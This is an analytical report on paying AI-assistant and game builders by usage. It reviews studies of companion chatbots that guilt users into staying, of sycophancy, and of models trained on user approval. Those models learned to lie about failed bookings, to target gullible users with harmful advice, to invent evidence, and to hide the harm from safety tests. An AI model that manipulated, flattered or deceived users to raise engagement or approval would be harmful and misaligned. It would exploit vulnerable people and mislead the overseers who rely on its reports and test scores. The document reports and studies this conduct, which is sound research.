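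An assistant that only replies to typed messages would be harder to leave running. But a marketplace that paid by the minute could have the same problem with voice assistants or with agents that work in the background.

Copying saves a developer the work of inventing something popular. For *Speculators Inside the Slop Factory*, Nielsen and Chia (2026) interviewed 17 Roblox creators aged 13 to 24, and all of them brought up copied games or assets. Several complained about low-quality, unoriginal games assembled from ready-made parts. Roblox still paid for playing time when the interviews took place, but Nielsen and Chia didn't try to isolate the effect of that pay. They mainly blame the platform's fees, its unpredictable recommendations and the small chance of success. In any case, Roblox developers earn most of their money from sales.

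In response to copying, Epic has since July 2025 automatically blocked new islands whose title or picture is nearly identical to another developer's, and it may recommend an island less if the resemblance is weaker. When existing islands share a picture, only the first to publish it can keep using it in updates without a penalty. For a shared title, that right goes to the island with the most users in the past 96 hours, according to Epic Games' *Introducing Content Pre-Checks and Discover Filtering for Fortnite Islands* (2025). A copy that became more popular than the original could therefore keep the name. In March 2026 Epic also banned developers from publishing several copies of one island to manipulate visibility or engagement.

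### Videos on a treadmill

In the Roblox game Steal an Egg, players could make their characters faster by training on a treadmill. While they trained, short videos played one after another, and the character sped up for as long as the player stayed on the screen, according to Inven Global's *Roblox Blocks 'Rewarded Infinite Scroll' on Kids' Accounts*. Players could also pay for speed.

In August 2026 Roblox barred games that reward people for watching endless feeds from appearing in Kids and Select, its services for younger players. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox restricts reward-driven media feeds in Kids and Select* reports that the ban applies even if watching isn't necessary, as long as an average user would think it was. Roblox's own rewarded advertisements are exempt because players have to start each one and can watch only a limited number. The game Steal an Egg later returned without its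 video feed, according to TechSpot.

Roblox's engagement payments don't explain the treadmill well, because they stop after ten minutes and exclude players who haven't spent money recently. Developers are more likely to be motivated by sales and recommendations. Roblox's *Boost Your Discovery by Building Games People Want to Play* tells developers that long-term retention and monetization both affect how often Roblox shows their games. As on YouTube, changing the payments may have little effect if the recommendations still reward the same behavior.

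### From paying for time to paying for sales

Rec Room, a smaller platform for user-made games, announced in its *October Room Rewards Update* (2025) that it would end engagement pay altogether in January 2026. It said the program had "too heavily emphasized engagement" and under-rewarded rooms that led to purchases. Epic and Roblox kept their schemes but limited them to engagement from paying players. All three platforms tied payments more closely to revenue, which isn't necessarily better for players.

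Paying developers from sales can also reward manipulation. Since January 2026, Fortnite developers have been able to sell items inside their islands. They normally keep half of the value of those sales, but temporarily keep all of it. According to Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules Change Log* (2026), developers may not charge players without giving them something in return, and must disclose when an item gives its buyer a meaningful advantage.

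Epic also has rules for paid random items, commonly known as loot boxes, where players pay before they find out what they will get. Suppose a loot box costs $1 and has a 2% chance of containing a rare costume. Players who keep buying until they get it will spend $50 on average, but the chance of still not having it after 50 attempts is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

So more than a third of players would have spent $50 without getting the costume. In this case the developer profits from repeated spending, even if each purchase takes only a few seconds. Epic has also banned purchases that affect prize wheels, another game of chance.

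### What engagement pay has funded

Engagement pay has also supported work that players value. Fortnite developers had earned more than $1 billion by mid-2026, and their games accounted for 47% of all hours played in May, up from 38% a year earlier, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Unreal Engine for Fortnite creator payouts surpass $1bn* (2026). Better tools and promotion may have contributed to that growth. The makers of one such game, Pet Heroes Adventure, had spent nearly a year on it and kept adding new content and seasonal events. After Epic changed the pay formula in November 2025, another developer said they could no longer afford to keep making Fortnite games.

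Fortnite has also begun to pay outside developers indirectly for designing AI characters. Developers can now give a character a persona and a prompt and let players talk to it. If the character makes players stay longer or come back more often, its developer earns a larger share of the pool. In April 2026 Epic banned personas that act as romantic partners or are designed to give medical or mental health guidance. In the new persona rules, Epic doesn't mention flattery or pleading with players to stay, but its general rules, which include a ban on misleading players, also apply.

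## What can a builder change to raise usage, and do users respond?

Most builders can't retrain the model behind their assistant, but they can tell it how to behave. Experiments with chatbots and studies of companion apps show how people respond to some of the instructions a builder might write. This evidence is more direct than the evidence from videos and games because it comes from AI assistants. Almost none of it concerns builders whom a platform paid by usage, though, so it can suggest which changes such pay would reward but not how many builders would make them.

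### What the builder controls

| Means of raising use | Example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A pirate who is jealous of the user's friends | Builder |
| Greeting | The chat opens in the middle of a sea battle | Builder |
| Closing questions | Every reply ends by asking what the user will do next | Builder |
| Cliffhangers | A strange sail appears as the user says goodnight | Builder |
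| Praise and agreement | The bookkeeping assistant calls every plan shrewd | Builder and model |
| Expressions of need | The pirate says it will be lonely | Builder and model |
| Notifications | A message reaches the user's phone after a day away | Platform |
| Daily rewards and levels | The user earns free credits by opening the app | Platform |
| Message limits | A free user has to wait or pay after 50 messages | Platform |

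Many builders use only a few of these options. On Character.AI, a builder has to give a character only a name and a greeting. They can add a description of up to 500 characters and a "definition" of up to 32,000. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) found that only 33% of the characters they collected had the description and 4% had the definition. For most of these characters, the model therefore relies largely on the greeting and makes up the rest.

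Adding one sentence to an assistant's instructions can change its behavior considerably. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compared two versions of a chatbot whose instructions differed only in a sentence telling one of them to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning and in their reasons. With that sentence, 77% of the arguments the chatbot raised supported the user's initial leaning, compared with 62% without it. The sentence also made the chatbot more agreeable and more flattering in all 30 kinds of decision tested.

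### Keeping people after they say goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which gives the chatbot a chance to keep them talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of chat records. In very long conversations, the share could exceed 50%.

The researchers then tested how six companion apps responded to a goodbye. A language model played the user for four exchanges and then sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each was manipulative, such as one that made the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye. The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit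 corporation, produced none, so a companion app doesn't have to respond this way.

The audit couldn't show where the manipulation came from. On Character.AI, a plea to stay might come from the character maker's instructions, the platform's instructions or the model's training. But Replika, which offers a single companion rather than characters from outside builders, gave manipulative replies slightly more often than Character.AI did.

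To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read a goodbye and one of the replies, and then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the two. (The neutral reply was warmer in the first experiment than in the second.)

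| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages per person | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Complains that the user didn't answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

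All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral reply did. The reply that promised one more thing kept them chatting longest. People who read it rated it as more manipulative, but they were no more inclined to leave the app than people who read the neutral reply.

People seem to have stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those who heard that the chatbot had one more thing to say were more curious than the control group (about 68 points out of 100, compared with 51), but expected to enjoy continuing about as much. The reply worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to depend on a long relationship.

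Anger explained part of the increase in messages after the more forceful replies. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Others reassured the chatbot out of politeness. A builder paid per message earns as much from such a protest as from a message the user enjoys writing.

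Suppose the pirate's 200 users each have 30 conversations a month, with ten messages in each, and say goodbye in a fifth of those conversations. That makes 1,200 goodbyes. If the pirate answered each one by promising one more thing, and the effect in the experiment recurred every time, it would add about 4,000 messages to the usual 60,000. At half a cent per message, the builder would earn an extra $20. If the pirate instead pleaded that it needed the user, it would add only about 840 messages, or $4.

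The plea would also be riskier, because the builder would lose money if it drove away three of the 200 users, while the promise would have to drive away thirteen. But the experiment covered only a single conversation, and people may tire of either trick after a few nights. It also measured what people said about leaving the app, not whether anyone left.

The most effective type of manipulative reply, promising some benefit for staying, made up only about 16% of the manipulative replies in the audit, while 21% suggested that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot. If companies had tested farewells mainly to raise use, they would probably have chosen the promises more often. Many of the pleas may just be what a model writes when it plays an affectionate character.

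Expressions of affection may also prolong chats before anyone says goodbye. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Conversations tended to continue much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship. This is only a correlation in an extreme group of users, and people already absorbed in a chat may both prompt such messages and stay longer.

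### What happens when people try to quit

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) told the companions in five popular apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Most expressed sadness or asked for a reason. Nomi's companion replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss the user deeply. Linky's and Replika's asked why the user wanted to leave. The researchers sent each app only one message of this kind, so the test shows that these replies occur but not how often.

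Rauh and colleagues also recorded 276 examples of "dark patterns", designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. Many were on screens that an outside builder couldn't change. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency when they first open the app each day, and Linky and Paradot also give it to users who turn on notifications. Linky puts its daily reward on the subscription page, so people see the subscription offer whenever they collect the reward.

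Three of the apps, Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot, have stores of user-made characters and reward the makers of popular ones with in-app currency. That is close to a usage-based payout, even if the makers can't turn it into cash. But Nomi and Replika, which have no such stores, also resisted when the user tried to leave. In the two categories of dark patterns that the researchers counted app by app, Nomi had 37 and Replika had 50, compared with 31 to 35 on each of the others. These counts mostly concern the apps' own screens, so they are little evidence of how the rewards affect characters.

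Longer relationships can produce more extreme behavior from AI companions. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on accounts from 16 people who had romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and sometimes started arguments. One sent a suicide threat when its user suggested ending the relationship.

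Chen and Hiniker recruited people through online communities and approached some who had posted about their relationships, so the participants' accounts can't show how common such behavior is. The study also doesn't separate what the companies designed from what users asked for, and many companion apps let users choose the companion's background and personality.

### What became popular on Character.AI

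Users create most of Character.AI's millions of characters, so the site shows what outside builders make and which of their characters attract people. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected the public descriptions of 5.76 million characters by about 338,000 creators. They compared 1,468 of the most popular English-language characters with 1,000 chosen at random. The typical popular character had about 29 million interactions, and the typical random one had about 800.

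| What the description included | Popular characters | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| An imbalance of power | 26% | 16% |
| An unhealthy attachment, such as jealousy or obsession | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

Jealous and obsessive characters were twice as common among the popular ones. Some of that difference may arise because popular characters have fuller descriptions, which gave the researchers more details to find. Their descriptions were more likely to state a gender (88% compared with 76%), an age (23% compared with 16%) and an ethnicity (16% compared with 10%). Popular characters may also owe their success to a famous name, a creator with many followers or a prominent place on the site. And a description shows what the creator wanted, which may differ from what the character says in a chat.

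Characters can be popular without praising the user. Lee and Joseph list the ten most-used characters in their collection, and four of them greet the user with an insult or a threat. Sukuna, a villain from a Japanese comic, begins with "Bow down before me, you fool." Alice the Bully bumps into the user on purpose and calls them a dweeb. The list also includes a psychologist who politely asks what brings the user here. A builder who wanted to earn more from messages might conclude from this list that a dramatic opening matters more than a compliment.

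Character.AI doesn't appear to have paid these creators by usage. Users on Reddit gave other reasons for making and using characters, such as romance, storytelling and emotional support. Possessive characters apparently became popular without usage pay, so finding many of them in a store that pays builders wouldn't show that the payments were responsible.

Pay could still make obsessive characters more common. Character.AI publishes how many interactions each character gets, so anyone hoping to earn money can see which ones to copy. If paid builders copied the popular characters closely, the share of obsessive characters could rise from the 9% in the random sample toward the 18% among the popular ones. Public counts can encourage copying even without pay, since some creators enjoy having an audience.

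Use on Character.AI is also very uneven. In Lee and Joseph's data, 1.6% of characters account for more than 80% of all interactions. Suppose a store with the same pattern has 1,000 assistants and divides $10,000 a month among their builders by usage. The top 16 would earn about $500 each, and the other 984 about $2 each. A hook that raised use by half would then be worth about $230 a month to a top builder and $1 to an ordinary one. Most builders would have little financial reason to add one, unless they thought it might move them into the top group. The few builders with a strong reason to add one would also have most of the users.

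Character.AI's audience has probably changed since researchers collected these data, between July 2024 and August 2025. The site banned people under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025, and minors' tastes may have influenced which characters were popular before then.

### Do people come back for flattery?

Most models already tend to flatter users, so a builder doesn't have to write anything to get a flattering assistant. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* compared 11 models with human advisers, using questions that included 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which Reddit users had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of these conflicts.

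Two experiments then tested whether people like such answers. In one, 804 people read about a conflict and saw a response that either supported the person described or agreed with the human verdict against them. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both, people rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A later version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

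These findings suggest that a builder could lose users by making an assistant more critical. They don't show how many it would lose, because the participants reported only their intentions. The experiments compared a supportive chatbot with one that challenged people about their own conduct, so they didn't test whether someone who already has a supportive chatbot would prefer an even more supportive one.

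### More flattery than usual

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* did make that comparison, in an experiment where 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, estimate a tax bill or divide $3 with a stranger. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned the decision to no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with the version that had the extra sentence. The chats lasted up to four minutes, and each person then made a final decision.

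If sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favor, chatting should widen the gap between those who lean toward a high answer and those who lean toward a low one. The ordinary chatbot did the opposite. It lowered the answers of the first group by 0.113 standard deviations and raised those of the second by 0.103, so the gap changed by

$$-0.113 - 0.103 = -0.216$$

standard deviations. Without a chat, the gap was about 1.03, so the ordinary chatbot closed roughly a fifth of it. This surprised specialists. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap.

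This is probably because the chatbot also gave people useful information. Most of its arguments supported the user's view, but some didn't, and the user may not have considered those before. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations after a chat. So an assistant can be measurably sycophantic and still leave people better off than having no assistant.

Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed most of its effect on the gap. With the added sentence, it narrowed the gap by only 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. It also seemed to reduce people's errors less than the ordinary chatbot did, while making them more certain of their answers. An overly agreeable bookkeeping assistant might therefore be no worse than no help, but worse than the same assistant without the instruction to agree.

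People rated the more sycophantic version slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later decision, though that difference is only weakly significant. A builder who wanted users to return would have gained more by switching models than by adding sycophancy. People were about five percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o.

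*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that people preferred a chatbot about as sycophantic as the leading commercial models to a less sycophantic one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* started from roughly the commercial level and found that people slightly disliked an increase. Both results fit the possibility that users prefer about as much sycophancy as ordinary models already provide. If so, paying builders by usage gives them more reason to keep the existing flattery than to add to it.

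The preferred amount may differ in other kinds of conversation. Someone dividing $3 with a stranger has less pride at stake than someone describing a quarrel with their sister, and neither study followed people who return to the same character for months. The added sentence also told the chatbot to build confidence in a decision, not to admire or love the user.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also examines whether companies are supplying more sycophancy over time. The researchers sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none did so as strongly as the chatbot with the added sentence. Sycophancy rose slightly among models released since 2024, but the trend was not significant. Even if the rise were real, models would take about ten years to reach that chatbot's level.

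This is reassuring about the models but less so about a store of customised assistants, because a builder could bring an assistant to the same level in a minute by adding the sentence. A marketplace that tested only the underlying models would therefore learn little about its assistants.

### Users who notice

Some users recognize flattery and try to get rid of it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 in a Reddit community about ChatGPT. Users said they tested the chatbot by giving it deliberately bad business ideas, pretending to be someone else or asking another model the same question. Some lost trust in its answers when it contradicted itself to agree with them. Others wrote instructions that asked for criticism.

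Some users were also annoyed by ChatGPT's closing questions, such as "Would you like me to...", which they saw as an attempt to keep them engaged. Adding a question to every reply could therefore put off users who notice the pattern, though it might still lead others to send more messages.

Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for words related to flattery, so their data can't show what share of users notice it or stop using an assistant because of it. They also found that some people wanted affirmation, especially those dealing with trauma, poor mental health or isolation. Relying on annoyed users to drive flattering assistants out of the marketplace would help these people least.

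The way an assistant agrees may affect whether users notice its sycophancy. Noshin and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophancy reduced trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because its agreement seemed inauthentic or manipulative. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* cites a study by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattery increased trust. A user may become suspicious if the bookkeeping assistant calls their tax plan brilliant, but if it just says, wrongly, that the family holiday is deductible, its tone gives them no warning.

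People may keep using a chatbot even when they notice a problem with it. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and eight also kept diaries for four weeks. Participants valued the immediate, nonjudgmental help. Some also worried about becoming dependent or hearing only their own side of a story, but kept using the chatbots because other support was too expensive, unavailable or embarrassing to ask for. One had considered a therapy service but couldn't afford it even with a discount.

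## What happens to a model optimised for audience response?

In the farewell and flattery experiments, researchers chose which changes to test. A company or builder can also try many versions and keep whichever gets the best response from users. Experiments that select versions this way show what a model can learn to do without anyone asking for it. They are direct evidence about AI models but not about paid builders. Most used simulated audiences.

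### How the loop works

A model produces several versions of a reply, and the company scores each one by how users respond, such as by how many further messages they send or whether they give a thumbs-up. The company keeps the versions with the highest scores and repeats the process from those. When a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure, researchers call it reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists sycophancy as one of its main forms.

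Companies can train the model to write more replies like the highest-scoring ones, which changes its internal weights. They can also leave the weights unchanged, have the model write several replies to each message, and send only the one that scores highest.

A builder who can do neither can still run the loop on an assistant's instructions. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and Carroll automate this with a program called GEPA. GEPA runs an assistant on a batch of examples and scores its replies. A second language model reads the examples, the replies and their scores, then proposes better instructions. GEPA repeats the process, keeping the instructions that score best. According to *Steering without retraining*, this method can match reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a model on a score, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

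A builder could also test instructions by hand on real users, but would need a lot of traffic. Suppose the pirate's conversations average 10 messages, with a standard deviation of 10, and a new greeting raises the average to 11. By a common rule of thumb, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about

$$16 \times \left(\frac{10}{1}\right)^2 = 1{,}600$$

conversations with each greeting. The pirate's 200 users have 6,000 conversations a month, so the test would take about 16 days. An assistant with 100 conversations a month would need almost three years. Both would really take longer, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. The builder of a little-used assistant who tests greetings for a week will therefore mostly keep the lucky ones, unless a language model plays the users.

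### Longer chats at Chai

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its users' responses to optimise its chatbots. Paying people to rate replies would have been slow and expensive, so Chai used signals already in its records. It counted a reply as good if the user kept writing, didn't ask for a different reply, or gave it enough stars.

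Chai trained a small scoring model to predict these labels. Its chatbot, which ran on the early open model GPT-J, then wrote four possible replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score. The chatbot itself didn't change. In live tests against the same chatbot without scoring, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

Chai also followed groups of new users for 30 days and compared three versions of the scoring model.

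| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so the largest would raise the share of users still active from, say, 10% to 13%.

The version that lengthened conversations most did least to bring people back. A builder paid by the message would probably earn more in the end from the combined version. If the people who stayed had as many conversations as before, that version would bring in about 52% more messages on day 30 than no scoring, compared with 39% more for the version that only predicted further writing.

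Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who found the chatbot captivating would talk longer and return more often. Users gave star ratings to single replies, but the researchers didn't ask them what they thought of the extra time or measure loneliness, sleep or dependence. Their results also don't show how the winning replies differed from the losing ones, so the gains could have come from better stories, flattery or something else.

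Counting further messages also marks the last reply in every conversation as a failure, whatever the user's reason for leaving. A pirate character that wishes a tired user good night scores the same as one that bores them, and a bookkeeping assistant that solves a problem in one reply scores no better than one that gives up. This doesn't necessarily lead a chatbot to pressure users to stay, though. In the later audit of farewells, Chai's app gave fewer manipulative replies than any other except Flourish, although Chai may have changed its models by then.

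A platform can run this loop better than most builders. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, and the largest test used 24 million examples. The builder of a Poe server bot could still copy the method on a small scale, but generating four replies costs about four times as much as generating one, which would discourage builders who pay for inference.

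### What a model learns from approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on users' approval. Other language models played the users, because using real people would have been costly and perhaps unethical. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, picked out those with the best and worst ratings, and trained the model to write more like the best. They started with a small version of Llama, Meta's open model, that already had safety training.

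| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To say it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky choice | The user making the choice and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
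| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The model behaved well almost all the time before training, but it learned these habits within a few rounds. The researchers had designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from users who approve of it, but not how often real people do.

Williams and colleagues partly answered this objection by making most of the therapy users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to give such replies to those users and to treat the rest properly. Among the pirate's 200 users, that would be four people. The model could identify them because each conversation included a description of the user, which implied that the susceptible ones were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The targeting still worked when the researchers removed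 the hints of gullibility. An assistant that remembers earlier chats may have similar information about its users.

The researchers tried two fixes. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to improve the therapy conversations, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task, the model being trained stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

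Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed the changes, and detected no difference when only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible. The safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, so the better scores could mislead anyone who relied on them. Reading the model's reasoning was little help either, because it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

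### Approval from real users

The best-known case with real users is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI trains its models using a combination of scores for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update it added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

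This does not prove that the ratings caused the flattery, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer information, and each change had looked good separately. But the company acknowledged that user ratings sometimes favor agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI didn't require a test for sycophancy before a release. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI says, contrary to the New York Times reporting, that its testers hadn't explicitly raised sycophancy and were more worried about tone and style.

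OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, which it says removed much of the harm, and then restored the old version. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavior problems block a release even when user tests look good.

### When winning an audience leads to deception

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained small Qwen and Llama models to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians, and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people voted between two messages at a time, and the model learned from the winner. The table covers training in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. "False" includes misleading claims about a product.

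| Task and model | Votes won against the untrained model | False messages before training | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to be truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description didn't mention. But most messages contained no false claims, and the increases were usually small. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from the Qwen social media posts, where false posts rose from about 17 to 48 per thousand. In the sixth case, the Llama model won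 more votes on social media while becoming more accurate.

The paper's abstract also makes the rise in deception that accompanied higher sales look larger than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by facts such as age, education and income. The trained models again won more votes, and misleading sales pitches again became more common. But disinformation in the election task didn't rise on average, and on social media it fell in three of four cases.

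Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to its result with the simulated audience. So the ability to persuade carried over to humans, at least in sales. This doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them. The participants never received a product, so they couldn't find out that the watch case wasn't silicone and stop trusting the seller. Someone who uses a bookkeeping assistant every week has more chances to notice false claims.

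Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a larger effect with stronger training. Their models played the prosecutor in historical London criminal trials and scored higher the more they convinced a simulated juror that the defendant was guilty. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count invented claims. With a stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Honest tactics such as logical argument also tended to work, but the models earned no extra score for being honest. Persuading a juror differs from keeping a user in a chat, so this is evidence about scores that ignore honesty rather than about engagement itself.

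### Fixes and their costs

Wei and colleagues first tried telling the models which tactics to avoid. This reduced the number of dishonest or coercive tactics per case by 6% for one model and 14% for the other, but the effect wore off as training continued. The models sometimes used a tactic even after identifying it as forbidden in their reasoning.

Teaching a model to recognize invented claims had almost no effect on how many forbidden tactics it used. Subtracting points for each forbidden tactic worked better. It cut their number by more than half, and by up to 72% if the model first studied honest examples from a stronger model. But models trained with the penalty were less persuasive than those trained without it.

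Leaving user ratings out of training wouldn't remove flattery either. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. Such models first learn from large amounts of text, then from example answers, and later from comparisons that mark one of two answers as better. The models were about as sycophantic before the comparison stage as at the end of training, although researchers have usually blamed the comparisons for sycophancy. The comparisons raised sycophancy in only four of nine tests, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

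This finding doesn't contradict the experiments of Williams and colleagues, because their model kept adapting to the reactions of its own users, whereas the open models learned from fixed sets of comparisons. The finding may help explain why ordinary models flatter users even if nobody has trained them on engagement.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing sycophancy may lead a model to resist its users even when they give it good reasons to change its answer. For example, the bookkeeping assistant should change its answer if a client finds a missing receipt.

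### Builders who only write instructions

Biddulph and Carroll tested whether instructions alone could produce the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues had trained into a model. Their simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas. Some had a history of following AI advice without question, and others usually checked it. The assistant scored higher for agreeing with the trusting users.

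GEPA found the strategy without changing the model, by writing instructions for the assistant to search its memory of the user, then confirm a believer's suspicions as real but tell a skeptic that the same kind of suspicion was a delusion or a stress reaction. As in the earlier study, the researchers had built a score that rewarded this strategy. A pay scheme would reward it only if trusting users wrote more to an assistant that agreed with them.

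However, in two of Biddulph and Carroll's three settings, no instructions found by the search scored as well as a trained model. The instructions also usually described the trick in plain English, so a builder could read and delete it. Deleting that description reduced the bad behavior, though leftover phrases sometimes preserved some of it. If the model already flatters people, the instructions may not mention flattery.

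How far a builder can push an assistant also depends on the model. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *The Missing Red Line*, gave eight models the job of selling products that could harm the customer, and varied only the instructions. Under the harshest version, which included the line "Revenue is the only metric," six of the models seriously harmed or deceived the simulated customer in 17% to 41% of cases, compared with 2% for GPT-5.2 and none for Claude Opus 4.5. Grok 4.1, for instance, told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions. Claude Opus 4.5 was also the judge, but human raters largely agreed with its scores.

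The worst results from training probably don't apply to a builder who writes instructions for a well-protected model, because instructions don't change the model itself, while training can weaken its restraint, as it did in the trials. The milder results are more likely to apply, since there is no obvious reason why a model that refuses to lie about medicines would also refuse to write a cliffhanger or a compliment. A builder can find out which of these works by testing a few greetings.

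Some builders can also do more than write instructions. A Poe server bot can run on a model that the builder supplies. Williams and colleagues used a small open model and published their code, so their method does not require a large company.

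## Does the platform gain by restraining its builders?

The operator of a marketplace sets its rules, ranking and payments, so it has more power over engagement hooks than any single builder. Whether it gains by restraining builders depends largely on how it makes money. The best evidence comes from Character.AI, a platform full of user-made assistants, which had to disclose its finances when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. However, it doesn't appear to have paid the assistants' makers by usage.

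### What one user is worth

Suppose each reply costs the platform 0.1 cents to generate, and the platform pays the builder another 0.1 cents per message. Each user also costs 50 cents a month in storage, support and age checks. If a user pays a monthly fee of $F$ dollars and sends $n$ messages, and each message brings in $r$ dollars, then the platform's monthly profit from that user is

$$F - 0.50 + n(r - 0.002).$$

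Suppose a flat subscription has a fee of $10 and $r$ is zero. With advertising, the user pays nothing but sees an ad after every second message, which brings in 0.25 cents per message at $5 per thousand showings. With credits, the user pays 0.3 cents per message and no fee.

| Messages in a month | Subscription | Advertising | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $8.90 | −$0.35 | −$0.20 |
| 1,000 | $7.50 | $0 | $0.50 |
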